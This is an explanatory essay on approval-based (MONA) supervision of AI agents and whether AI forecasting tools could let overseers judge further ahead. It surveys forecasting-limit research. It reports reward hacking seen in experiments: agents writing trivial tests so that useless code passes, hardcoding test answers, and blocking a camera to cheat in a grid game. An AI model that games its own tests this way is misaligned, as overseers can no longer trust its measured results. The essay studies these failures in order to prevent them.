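# Whether AI-assisted overseers can extend the horizon of approval-based supervision

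## What is approval-based supervision, and how far ahead does it see?

Approval-based supervision trains an AI agent on an overseer's judgement of its actions rather than on their results. The overseer, which may be a person, a team or another AI system, estimates how useful each action will be and rewards the agent based on that estimate. AI safety researchers value the method mainly because a scheme that works for reasons the overseer does not understand earns no extra reward, so training does not push the agent towards it. However, the agent learns to plan only about as far ahead as the overseer can foresee. AI systems that forecast or simulate might help the overseer see further, but it is unclear how much further, or whether the safety benefit would remain.

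Approval-based supervision belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. It can be hard to tell which actions those were. A chess program that gets a single reward for winning after forty moves has no direct evidence about whether move 12 helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, puts a typical piece of mathematical reasoning at 500 to 30,000 tokens (fragments of words). Agents that browse the web or repair software take 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely use over 100,000 tokens. If training spreads one final reward evenly over all those tokens, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same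 penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Much current work looks for better ways to divide the final reward among an agent's steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a method that blends credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, and adjusts the blend at each decision according to how improbable the model's words were at that point. Such methods still base a step's credit on what happened later, whereas approval-based supervision does not.

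### Two places foresight can come from

Write s for the situation the agent is in and a for the action it takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

often with a discount on the more distant ones. Because later rewards count towards earlier actions, the agent comes to behave as if it had planned. It gives up a pawn now because positions without that pawn went on to win. This is foresight from optimization, and it requires no understanding on anybody's part. Nobody has to know why the early move works, so long as the reward turned up afterwards.

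Foresight can also come from the reward itself. Whoever sets the rewards can think about the future and give higher rewards to actions that seem likely to help. An agent trained on these rewards will learn to take actions whose benefits come later, even if its training counts only the immediate reward for each action.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this second source alone. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. The rule is to choose the action that maximizes

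r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. There is no term for later rewards. In practice the developers let the agent play through whole tasks, cut the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then run an otherwise standard training update on the pieces. That is the "myopic" part. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under this rule has an incentive to influence its present state, its present reward and its present approval, but none to influence the states and rewards that come afterwards. (It does still have an incentive to make the present action look better to the overseer than it is.)

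Under this rule, the approval r_A must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. The overseer may deliberate for as long and with as many resources as they like, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly allow for prediction markets and entire research projects. But the overseer may not let the agent act in the world, watch what happens, and then score the action accordingly. That would carry the later reward back to the earlier action by another route, and the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning. Some ways of constructing approval fall between pure judgement and pure outcome, and their safety varies accordingly.

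Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the idea in 2014 as "approval-directed agents", long before it had its current name. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that the agent acts only on what looks good both to itself and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Researchers have since rewarded language models step by step, notably on mathematical problems, a practice called process supervision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is not enough by itself. If training still passes rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that looks good and also brings a high final reward, and undetected cheating can satisfy both. They extended Christiano's proposal with a formal rule,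 experiments, and an explicit ban on passing rewards back.

Under MONA, information about the long run can reach the agent only through r_A, or through habits it had before training. If r_A equals the total reward that a perfect player could still collect after the action, then maximizing r_I + r_A at each step is the same as playing perfectly over the whole task, as Farquhar and colleagues prove. The proof concerns the reward as written, so if that reward is flawed, perfect foresight about it includes foresight about how to exploit the flaw. They also tested removing approval altogether in Camera Dropbox, a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Without approval, the fully myopic agent could not learn the task.

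Less is known about the cases between those extremes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the DeepMind team's released data to confirm that the agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced perfect approval with a predictor that had to learn what good play looks like. Cheating stayed at zero, but in the best run with a learned predictor the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. I would not conclude much about learned overseers from that gap, because Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps and the original runs lasted about a million.

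### The experiment with tests

MONA aims to prevent a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn the reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the high reward. An early step can look harmless because the damage depends on a later one.

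Their test-driven development experiment shows how this happens. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a small programming problem in plain English. It first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then writes the program. A second copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. The reward for the program is the share of these tests it passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The model therefore helps determine how its own program is scored, as might happen wherever people rely on an AI system to help measure its own work.

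Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning credited the program's reward back to the tests, and MONA did not. After about 500 training steps, the two agents behaved differently. Asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent began returning a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on the reward measured in training and lower on good tests that the researchers had held back.

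A trivial test is still a correct test, so a grader that rewarded only correctness would give a MONA agent no reason to write a thorough one. When the podcast host Filan (2025) pressed David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, about this, Lindner said that the grading model probably scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, regardless of its instructions. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agents did not drift into writing trivial tests, and he said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The comparison still holds because both agents faced the same grader, but it supports only the narrower claim that myopic training removed the incentive to write bad tests. Any tendency to write good ones came from the grader's rough assessment of usefulness or from the model's prior habits.

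MONA also did not stop the agent from cheating within one step. Some programs listed the test inputs and returned the expected answer for each, though the penalty on long code limited this. Farquhar and colleagues consider such tricks easier to catch than schemes spread over several steps, which is a pragmatic argument rather than a guarantee.

### The foresight horizon

In that experiment the grader had to look one step ahead, from the tests to the program. Many decisions require looking further ahead. Suppose an agent runs an online business and proposes a low-price subscription. Profit would fall for the first few months as existing customers switched to the cheaper plan. The later effect on profit depends on how many new customers the plan attracts and how many of them renew. That effect would be clear only after a year, but the overseer must approve or reject the proposal today.

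Outcome-based training would reward the proposal at the end of the year, based on the profit. It would also reward anything else that had raised the profit, perhaps including a cancellation page that customers couldn't find. Approval can give a useful signal about the subscription only if the overseer has some idea today of how the year will go.

The foresight horizon is the longest delay between an action and its effects at which approval still ranks candidate actions usefully better than a simple default rule. Measuring it requires many decisions of the same kind. For each delay d, G(d) is the average result of the actions that approval ranks highest minus that of the actions the default rule picks, both measured d after the decision. The horizon is the largest d at which G(d) exceeds m, the smallest improvement that justifies the overseer's attention.

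A weak default rule makes any overseer look far-sighted, so a claim about an overseer's horizon means little unless we also know the default. In a business where most new ideas fail, an overseer who rejects every proposal will be right most of the time without foreseeing anything. For the subscription, "keep the current prices" is a fair default, and approval has to do better than that.

Ranking actions is easier than predicting their outcomes. The overseer only needs to know whether next year's profit will be higher with the subscription than without it. When all the candidates have the same immediate reward, the order of the approvals determines the choice. Lindner told Filan that this is often the case for intermediate steps, where the reward is zero. When immediate rewards differ, the size of the approvals also matters. The subscription loses money at first, so approval for it has to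 be large enough to outweigh the loss.

The horizon describes an average, so the success or failure of one approved subscription does not show whether the overseer's horizon is longer or shorter than a year. The horizon also depends on both the overseer and the kind of decision. The same person might see two years ahead on warehouse leases but only two weeks ahead on advertising.

Several other lengths come up in discussions of this kind of training, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

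| Length | What it measures | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | How much the agent does before the next reward or response from its environment | One proposal |
| Task | How long the whole job lasts | Running the business, perhaps for years |
| Optimization horizon | How many steps of reward training counts towards an action | One step under MONA; the whole task under ordinary training |
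| Foresight horizon | How long a delay approval can span and still beat the default | A year or more, if the overseer can judge the plan today |

Shortening an agent's steps does not make their consequences appear sooner. The effects of a new price take a year to appear, even though publishing it takes a second. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but they do so to limit what an agent can get away with inside one step.

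A task can last much longer than the foresight horizon. Three months in, the overseer can see sign-ups and cancellations and use them to judge the agent's next proposal. The constraint on approval allows this because the results of an action may inform the rewards for later actions, but never the reward for that action itself. An overseer who sees a month ahead can therefore supervise years of work, as long as each useful action shows some sign of its worth within the month. The subscription is hard to supervise because it looks like a mistake until late in the year.

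The optimization horizon is the length that developers can set directly, and it can partly stand in for foresight. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval and then let training count rewards from more steps ahead. With very noisy approval the agent needed this longer optimization horizon to perform well. But longer optimization horizons also made it more likely that the agent would block the camera. A developer whose overseer cannot see far enough can thus make up some of the difference from outcomes, at the risk of bringing back the behaviour MONA was meant to remove. (Noise of this kind makes approval worse across the board, so the experiment does not measure how approval decays with delay, which is what the foresight horizon is about.)

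That trade would be less necessary if the overseer could see further ahead. The person deciding on the subscription could ask an AI system to forecast renewals, test the new price on simulated customers, or have a second model look for flaws in the agent's case for it. What happens to the foresight horizon when the overseer has such tools?

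## Is the horizon set by the overseer's skill or by the world?

Tools can extend the foresight horizon only if the overseer is missing something that a tool could supply. Someone judging the low-price subscription may never have looked at how often customers renew, or may reason badly from the figures they have. Better data, reasoning or software could correct either mistake, so these are skill limits. But the result may also depend on a competitor that doesn't exist yet. No forecaster could predict that from information anyone can obtain today, so this is an intrinsic limit.

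For most decisions, both the overseer's skill and the world limit the horizon. How much further the overseer could see with better forecasts depends on how forecast error grows with time. Halving the error can double the horizon, extend it by a few weeks, or barely change it.

### Three ways for error to grow

Let the tolerable error Δ be the largest forecast error at which approval still beats the default rule by enough to matter. The foresight horizon T is the delay at which the forecast error reaches Δ. The numbers below were chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them on a real overseer.

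Suppose the error grows steadily, by an amount r each month. Then

T = Δ / r.

If Δ is 4 units and r is 1 unit a month, the overseer sees 4 months ahead. Halving r doubles that to 8 months. For example, if an overseer has the monthly cancellation rate slightly wrong, the forecast of customer numbers drifts a little further off every month, and correcting half of the mistake keeps the forecast usable for about twice as long. But unforeseeable events may limit how far r can fall. If they contribute 0.4 of the original 1 unit a month and the overseer's own mistakes contribute the other 0.6, even a perfectly skilled overseer sees only 4 / 0.4 = 10 months ahead.

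Errors can also compound. If the subscription spreads by word of mouth, a small mistake about how many friends each customer brings in becomes a larger mistake about the next round of customers, who bring in friends of their own. Write δ for the error at the start and λ for its growth rate. The error after a time t is δ multiplied by e to the power λt, and it reaches Δ at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If the error doubles every month, this formula just counts the doublings between δ and Δ. When Δ is 16 times δ there are four doublings, so the horizon is 4 months. Halving δ makes room for one more doubling and gives 5 months. Cutting δ tenfold gives about 7.3. To reach the 8 months that steady growth yielded for a single halving, the overseer would have to cut the initial error sixteenfold, and to see a whole year ahead, 256-fold. Compounding sets no ceiling on the horizon, but every extra month costs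 another halving of the error. (Slowing the growth rate would help much more. However, if the doubling comes from how customers behave rather than from faults in the overseer's model, no forecasting tool can slow it.)

The horizon does have a ceiling if small errors double faster than large ones. Suppose an error of half the tolerable size takes 1 month to double, an error of a quarter that size takes 1/2 month, an eighth takes 1/4 month, and so on. An overseer who starts four doublings below Δ has

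1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 months.

Starting five doublings below gives a horizon of 1.94 months. With n doublings the total is 2(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which never reaches 2, so an overseer with a million times the precision would still see less than two months ahead. Nothing in this example is random, but the limit is intrinsic because no measurement is exact and any error, however small, makes prediction fail in under two months.

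| How error grows | Starting horizon | Error cut by half | Error cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily (the cut is to the monthly rate) | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| Doubling every month (the cut is to the initial error) | 4 months | 5 months | about 7.3 months |
| Doubling faster the smaller it is (the cut is to the initial error) | 1.875 months | 1.94 months | about 1.99 months |

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a ceiling of this kind. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that observers cannot distinguish certain deterministic fluid systems from systems with real chance in them. He described a mechanism, restated in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, in which small-scale errors spread to larger scales, and errors double faster at smaller scales. An error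 about a gust soon becomes an error about a thunderstorm, and later about the weather over a whole region.

*Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (Lutsko, 2019) gives the example of a weather model and observations accurate down to 10 km, with a forecast that becomes useless once errors reach a scale of 100 km. Improving the resolution to 5 km adds only a little more warning, because errors at that scale grow so quickly. Each further halving, to 2.5 km and then 1.25 km, adds less than the one before. Lorenz put the limit at around two weeks.

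Lorenz's conclusion depends on how a fluid's energy is spread between large and small motions. Leung explains in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?* that Lorenz compared two such distributions and extrapolated that the ceiling would disappear if the energy fell off steeply enough towards the small scales. Meteorologists widely accept his theory, but they have been less comfortable with its underlying model, which combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a questionable choice of energy distribution. Because a market is not a fluid, applying the ceiling to the subscription would require showing that small mistakes about customers also grow faster than large ones.

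Weather forecasting is the standard example of a field with an intrinsic limit, but forecasters may not have reached that limit and may still often be limited by their skill. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of slightly different starting conditions for regional forecasts and found that the largest initial errors were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such forecasts may often fail because of large-scale errors, and not only because tiny errors grow to larger scales. Better observation could reduce the large-scale errors.

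### Ranking actions when outcomes are unpredictable

An overseer can sometimes rank two actions even when their results are too far in the future to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treat approval as an estimate of improvement, so it compares an action with what would have happened otherwise. Events that would affect both futures equally do not change the estimate.

Write next year's profit under each plan as

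with the subscription: a + C + u
with the current prices: b + C + v

Here a and b are what the plans would earn in an ordinary year, C is the effect of events that hit both equally, such as a new tax, and u and v are the luck peculiar to each plan. Subtracting gives

(a − b) + (u − v),

and C is gone. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that C typically adds or removes $10,000 and that u and v each add or remove $2,000, all independently. An overseer who knew a and b exactly would still miss either plan's profit by about $10,200. The same overseer would miss the difference between them by only about $2,800. If the subscription is worth $5,000 more in an ordinary year, that advantage is lost in the noise of either forecast taken alone but is fairly clear in the comparison.

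The benefit depends on how much of the luck is shared. If none is shared, the difference between the two profits is harder to predict than either profit alone, because it contains two independent sources of error.

Training also averages over many decisions, so approval can steer an agent towards actions that do better on average even when luck dominates each result. A casino owner, similarly, cannot predict a single spin of the roulette wheel but knows which bets favour the house. Since the horizon describes an average, it may lie well beyond the point at which the overseer can no longer usefully forecast single outcomes.

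Shared events no longer cancel out when the action changes how much they affect the business. Suppose a recession would cost the business $10,000 at current prices but only $4,000 with the subscription, because customers who would have left switch to the cheaper plan. A recession would then shift the comparison by $6,000 in the subscription's favor. To rank the plans, the overseer has to estimate how likely a recession is, which would be unnecessary if the losses were equal. Borrowing to expand is an even clearer case, since a bad month that a debt-free business would survive may bankrupt one with loan payments.

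Cancellation also weakens with time because the action changes what happens later. The subscription attracts different customers, who talk to different people, and a rival may cut its prices in response. For a while the two futures still share most of their events. But where errors compound, the choice between the plans acts like an initial error, and the futures diverge. Eventually they may share so little that nothing cancels. At that delay, an advantage is visible only if it holds on average across all the ways the year might go.

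How much this helps an overseer is an empirical question. But it means that studies of outcome prediction measure something related to the foresight horizon rather than the horizon itself, and these studies make up most of the evidence on how far ahead people can see.

### What forecasters have managed

There are few good tests of long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, points out that past forecasts were often too vague to be judged true or false. Even precise ones can be hard to check if the agency that measured the relevant figure no longer does so reliably.

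The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts that avoid these problems. In 1988 and again in 1997, he asked specialists and well-educated generalists for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores the answers after the full 25 years, using the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. The paper's default rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the true frequency of change over that period.

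| Delay | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: default | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All the forecasters' errors grew with the delay, but so did the default rule's. The nuclear specialists had no lead over the default at 5 years, but they led it by 0.06 at 10 years and 0.05 at 25. By the measure that matters for approval, they therefore still had some foresight at 25 years. On borders the lead had fallen to 0.02 by then, though forecasters still gave higher probabilities on average to the changes that happened than to those that didn't (37% against 14% among the specialists). The default was also hard to beat, because it used the true frequencies, which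 nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to forecasts about borders, where error also grew 2.5 times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the science of building a bomb is better developed than the science of secession. If so, border forecasters are limited by the skill of their whole field, and that limit might move if the field advanced. It is equally possible that borders depend more on accidents, and the scores would look the same under either explanation.

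One result does point to skill. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, where a plain average also did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to pool what different people know. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement at that range was random error in turning hunches into probabilities. An overseer can remove such error fairly easily by asking more people, or perhaps more models.

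This evidence is thin. Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on only three countries whose status changed: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters some chance of doing well, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Three delays are also too few to show whether error grew steadily or compounded.

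Forecasters have done much worse with individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 research teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They also received the outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than real forecasting, where no outcomes are known yet.

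Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on families the teams had not seen, using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 on school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother when the child was born and one about the child or household when the child was 9, did nearly as well as the best entry and better than many others.

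Some of the same researchers then interviewed 40 families from the study. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of failure. Irreducible error comes from events that the earlier data could not reveal, such as the death of a parent during the child's teens, an example Lundberg gives in Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life*. Learning error comes from the algorithm's failure to find patterns that the data do contain. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Interviews are a good way to discover where errors come from, but 40 of them cannot establish how much of the total error each source explains.

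The low scores are also weaker evidence about approval than they might seem. The teams had to predict which families would do better than others. A caseworker deciding whether to offer a family help with the rent needs to know whether that family will do better with the help than without it, and the challenge did not test that. A parent's death can make a family's outcome hard to predict, but it would often affect the family about equally with or without the help, leaving the comparison unchanged.

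Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied a task closer to an overseer's. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only what was known before anyone had reposted it. Many earlier researchers had based their predictions on how a post did at first, which works much better because early success tends to lead to more. An overseer giving approval is not allowed to wait for early results.

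Martin and colleagues took 852 million posts from February 2015, trained models on the first three weeks, and tested them on the last. The best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts for which they had complete information, and 0.42 on all of them. Nearly all of this came from how widely people had reposted the same user's previous posts. Models that used only information about content stayed below 0.05, and adding that information to a model that already included the user's record made no appreciable difference.

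That last finding counts against approval-based supervision. When an overseer compares several actions proposed by one agent, the agent's track record is the same for all of them, so it cancels just as a shared shock would. The overseer has to rank the proposals on their content, and these models could predict almost nothing from content. A model with an R² of 0.48 could therefore have very little ability to choose between two posts by the same person.

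Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier Twitter study that supports the point about averages. Its model explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts, but when the researchers grouped posts by predicted size, the predicted and actual averages matched almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. The averages still showed which kinds of post did better, even though luck dominated the results of individual posts.

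To find out how much of the remaining error was luck, Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of 7 million users and released the same content from the same user 1,000 times, so that any variation between runs was due to chance. With identical content and perfect knowledge of how infectious it was, the best possible R² was 0.93 at realistic settings. It fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by 15% between pieces of content, even though the predictor still knew each piece's exact value. More infectious content produces larger cascades, and larger cascades vary more. Mistaken estimates of infectiousness lowered R² further. They conclude that the practical ceiling is probably not far above what their models achieved.

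### Why a plateau is not proof

In the Fragile Families study, 160 teams using very different methods all reached about the same accuracy. This suggests an intrinsic limit to predictability but may not establish one. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) leans toward that interpretation, attributing the results to structural constraints on predicting how lives unfold.

For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining the entries improved the predictions very little. But all the teams had the same data, so if it lacked something important, their predictions would have been wrong in similar ways.

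Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, make this objection precise by splitting an outcome into parts:

outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from measuring the outcome better + gain from measuring the inputs better + chance

A plateau among many teams shows that the first of these gains is probably small, because the teams tried many models. It is not evidence about the gains from measurement, because no team could change what was measured or how. Both gains from measurement were possible in the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy, and the families themselves reported all six outcomes, including school grades.

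An earlier study of Twitter cascades reached an R² of about 0.34 and found that further details about the user or the content added little, so predictions seemed stuck at that level. Martin and colleagues reached between 0.42 and 0.48 with far more data and more features. They accept that new features or another class of model might improve on their score.

Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know how close current predictions are to the ceiling, since nobody knows what data will become available. They point to work with administrative records and with essays that children wrote about their lives, which they say is beginning to allow high accuracy. That work used other data to predict other outcomes, so it does not show that the Fragile Families scores would rise. Their argument weakens confident claims that better tools will help as much as it weakens confident claims of unpredictability.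 Calling an unexplained error "not yet predicted" does not settle whether it reflects a limit of skill or an intrinsic limit.

For an overseer the question is narrower, because an intrinsic limit here means one that no forecaster could pass using obtainable information. Perhaps a complete scan of every parent's arteries would have predicted some of the deaths. If nobody can do such scans, or the law forbids using them, those deaths are effectively random for a decision made this year. The boundary between skill and intrinsic limits therefore moves as new information becomes available, and an AI system may move it by reading records no human has time to read.

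The way gains change as forecasts improve is a better sign of an intrinsic limit than a plateau is. If each halving of the initial error adds the same amount to the horizon, errors are compounding, and the overseer can keep extending the horizon, but must halve the error again for each equal gain. If each halving adds about half as much as the last, there is a ceiling, which can be roughly located by adding up the shrinking gains. After only one or two improvements, both patterns look like stagnation. None of the studies above tracked gains in this way. They are also old by the standards of AI. The Fragile Families Challenge ran in 2017, the Twitter models used data from 2015, and the political forecasts date from before the turn of the century. Their results are a starting point for an AI-assisted overseer, but they cannot show where such an overseer would stop improving.

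### What better tools would buy

Suppose a business gives its overseer an AI system that makes better forecasts, and the overseer needs to see 12 months ahead to judge the subscription. If error grows steadily and the current horizon is 4 months, the system has to cut the monthly growth of error to a third of its current rate. A careful analysis of past renewals might be enough to do that. Further improvements would keep lengthening the horizon in proportion until only unforeseeable error remained.

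If errors double every month, each halving of the error in the overseer's initial picture of the business extends the horizon by one month. Extending it by eight months would require a picture 256 times as accurate. Tools that halved the error every year would look like remarkable progress, but they would lengthen the horizon by only one month a year. Someone who judged the tools by their accuracy would therefore expect a much longer horizon than the overseer would get.

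If small errors double faster than large ones, as in the example with a ceiling of two months, the best conceivable system adds less than four days to the starting horizon of 1.875 months. It can still help to ask a question that the overseer can answer despite larger errors. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when. Similarly, an overseer might stop forecasting profit month by month and ask only whether the subscription will have earned more than the current prices by the end of the year. If the pattern of doubling times continues upwards, so that an error of the originally tolerable size takes two months to double, then tolerating twice that error raises the ceiling from two months to four.

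In a real decision, errors can grow in several ways. Mistakes about renewals may accumulate steadily while mistakes about word of mouth compound, and the horizon ends when either becomes large enough to spoil the ranking. A tool that fixed the renewal forecast might extend the horizon by several months, until the mistakes about word of mouth became too large. At that point the overseer might gain more from having the agent first offer the subscription to a few hundred customers. The result of the trial would replace part of the forecast with an observation when the overseer judged the agent's next proposal.

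## Do AI forecasting tools let overseers judge further ahead?

The owner of the subscription business could ask an AI system today how many customers will renew next spring. Even if such systems forecast well, the owner may not forecast better with one, because people can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. And an owner who forecasts better one month ahead with the system's help may not forecast better twelve months ahead. Only an improvement at long delays extends the foresight horizon, and researchers have much less evidence about whether AI help produces one than about how accurate the systems are.

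### Where AI forecasters stand

Researchers usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record of predicting public events. The main comparison is *ForecastBench* (2024), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. In the first results, the AI models did worse than superforecasters.

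By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. The institute generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. These questions suit a system that can look up long histories, and in preliminary results 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

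The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last surveyed superforecasters. The institute extrapolates from them with a statistical method that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should show whether the objection matters.

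Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants can see the current market price. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026 had done worse than the price, and that none had done better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median had not beaten the price either. Someone judging a particular firm's new subscription has no market price to start from. The dataset results may be more relevant there, since a record of past renewals is also a data series.

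The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live contests between AI systems and people. In four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, a team of its best forecasters, the "Pros", beat a team of the best AI systems by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on Metaculus's scoring scale, though the 8.9-point lead could be due to chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that the Pros still led individual AI systems in May 2026. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

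On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards staying closest to the truth for longest, so a system that rereads the news every day can gain points late in the contest, when much of the answer is already visible. An overseer has to give approval at the start, before that later news is available.

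| Contest | Time to resolution | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | Preliminary scores about 10 days after entry | 17 AI entries above superforecasters |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Main ranking 50 days after entry | One named AI system above the superforecasters' median, nobody reliably above the market price |
| Metaculus Pros against AI teams | Quarterly contests | Pros ahead in all four, the last in mid-2025 |
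| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Up to about four months | AI first, second and fifth |

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The 2026 results make that prediction look riskier but don't refute it, because AI only drew level and the Cup mixed geopolitics with oil prices and disease outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events. Prospect gives political revolutions as an example, and a four-month contest will contain very few such events.

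*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that people may already be close to the intrinsic limit on how well such events can be predicted, though nobody yet knows where that limit is.

An AI system that only matched superforecasters would still be useful for training because it would be much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, 10,000 approvals would cost more than $100 million with people and tens of thousands of dollars with AI. Many developers could therefore afford to consult a system of similar accuracy about every step an agent takes, which no developer could do with superforecasters.

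### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on whether AI advice improves people's own forecasts. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the number of commercial flights on December 31 and the number of refugees and migrants who would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a much weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

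People with the careful assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and for people with the overconfident assistant it was 28% lower. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two assistants, but it is odd that the overconfident one helped at all. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers by 322%. The careful assistant overestimated migrants by 20% and underestimated papers by 55%.

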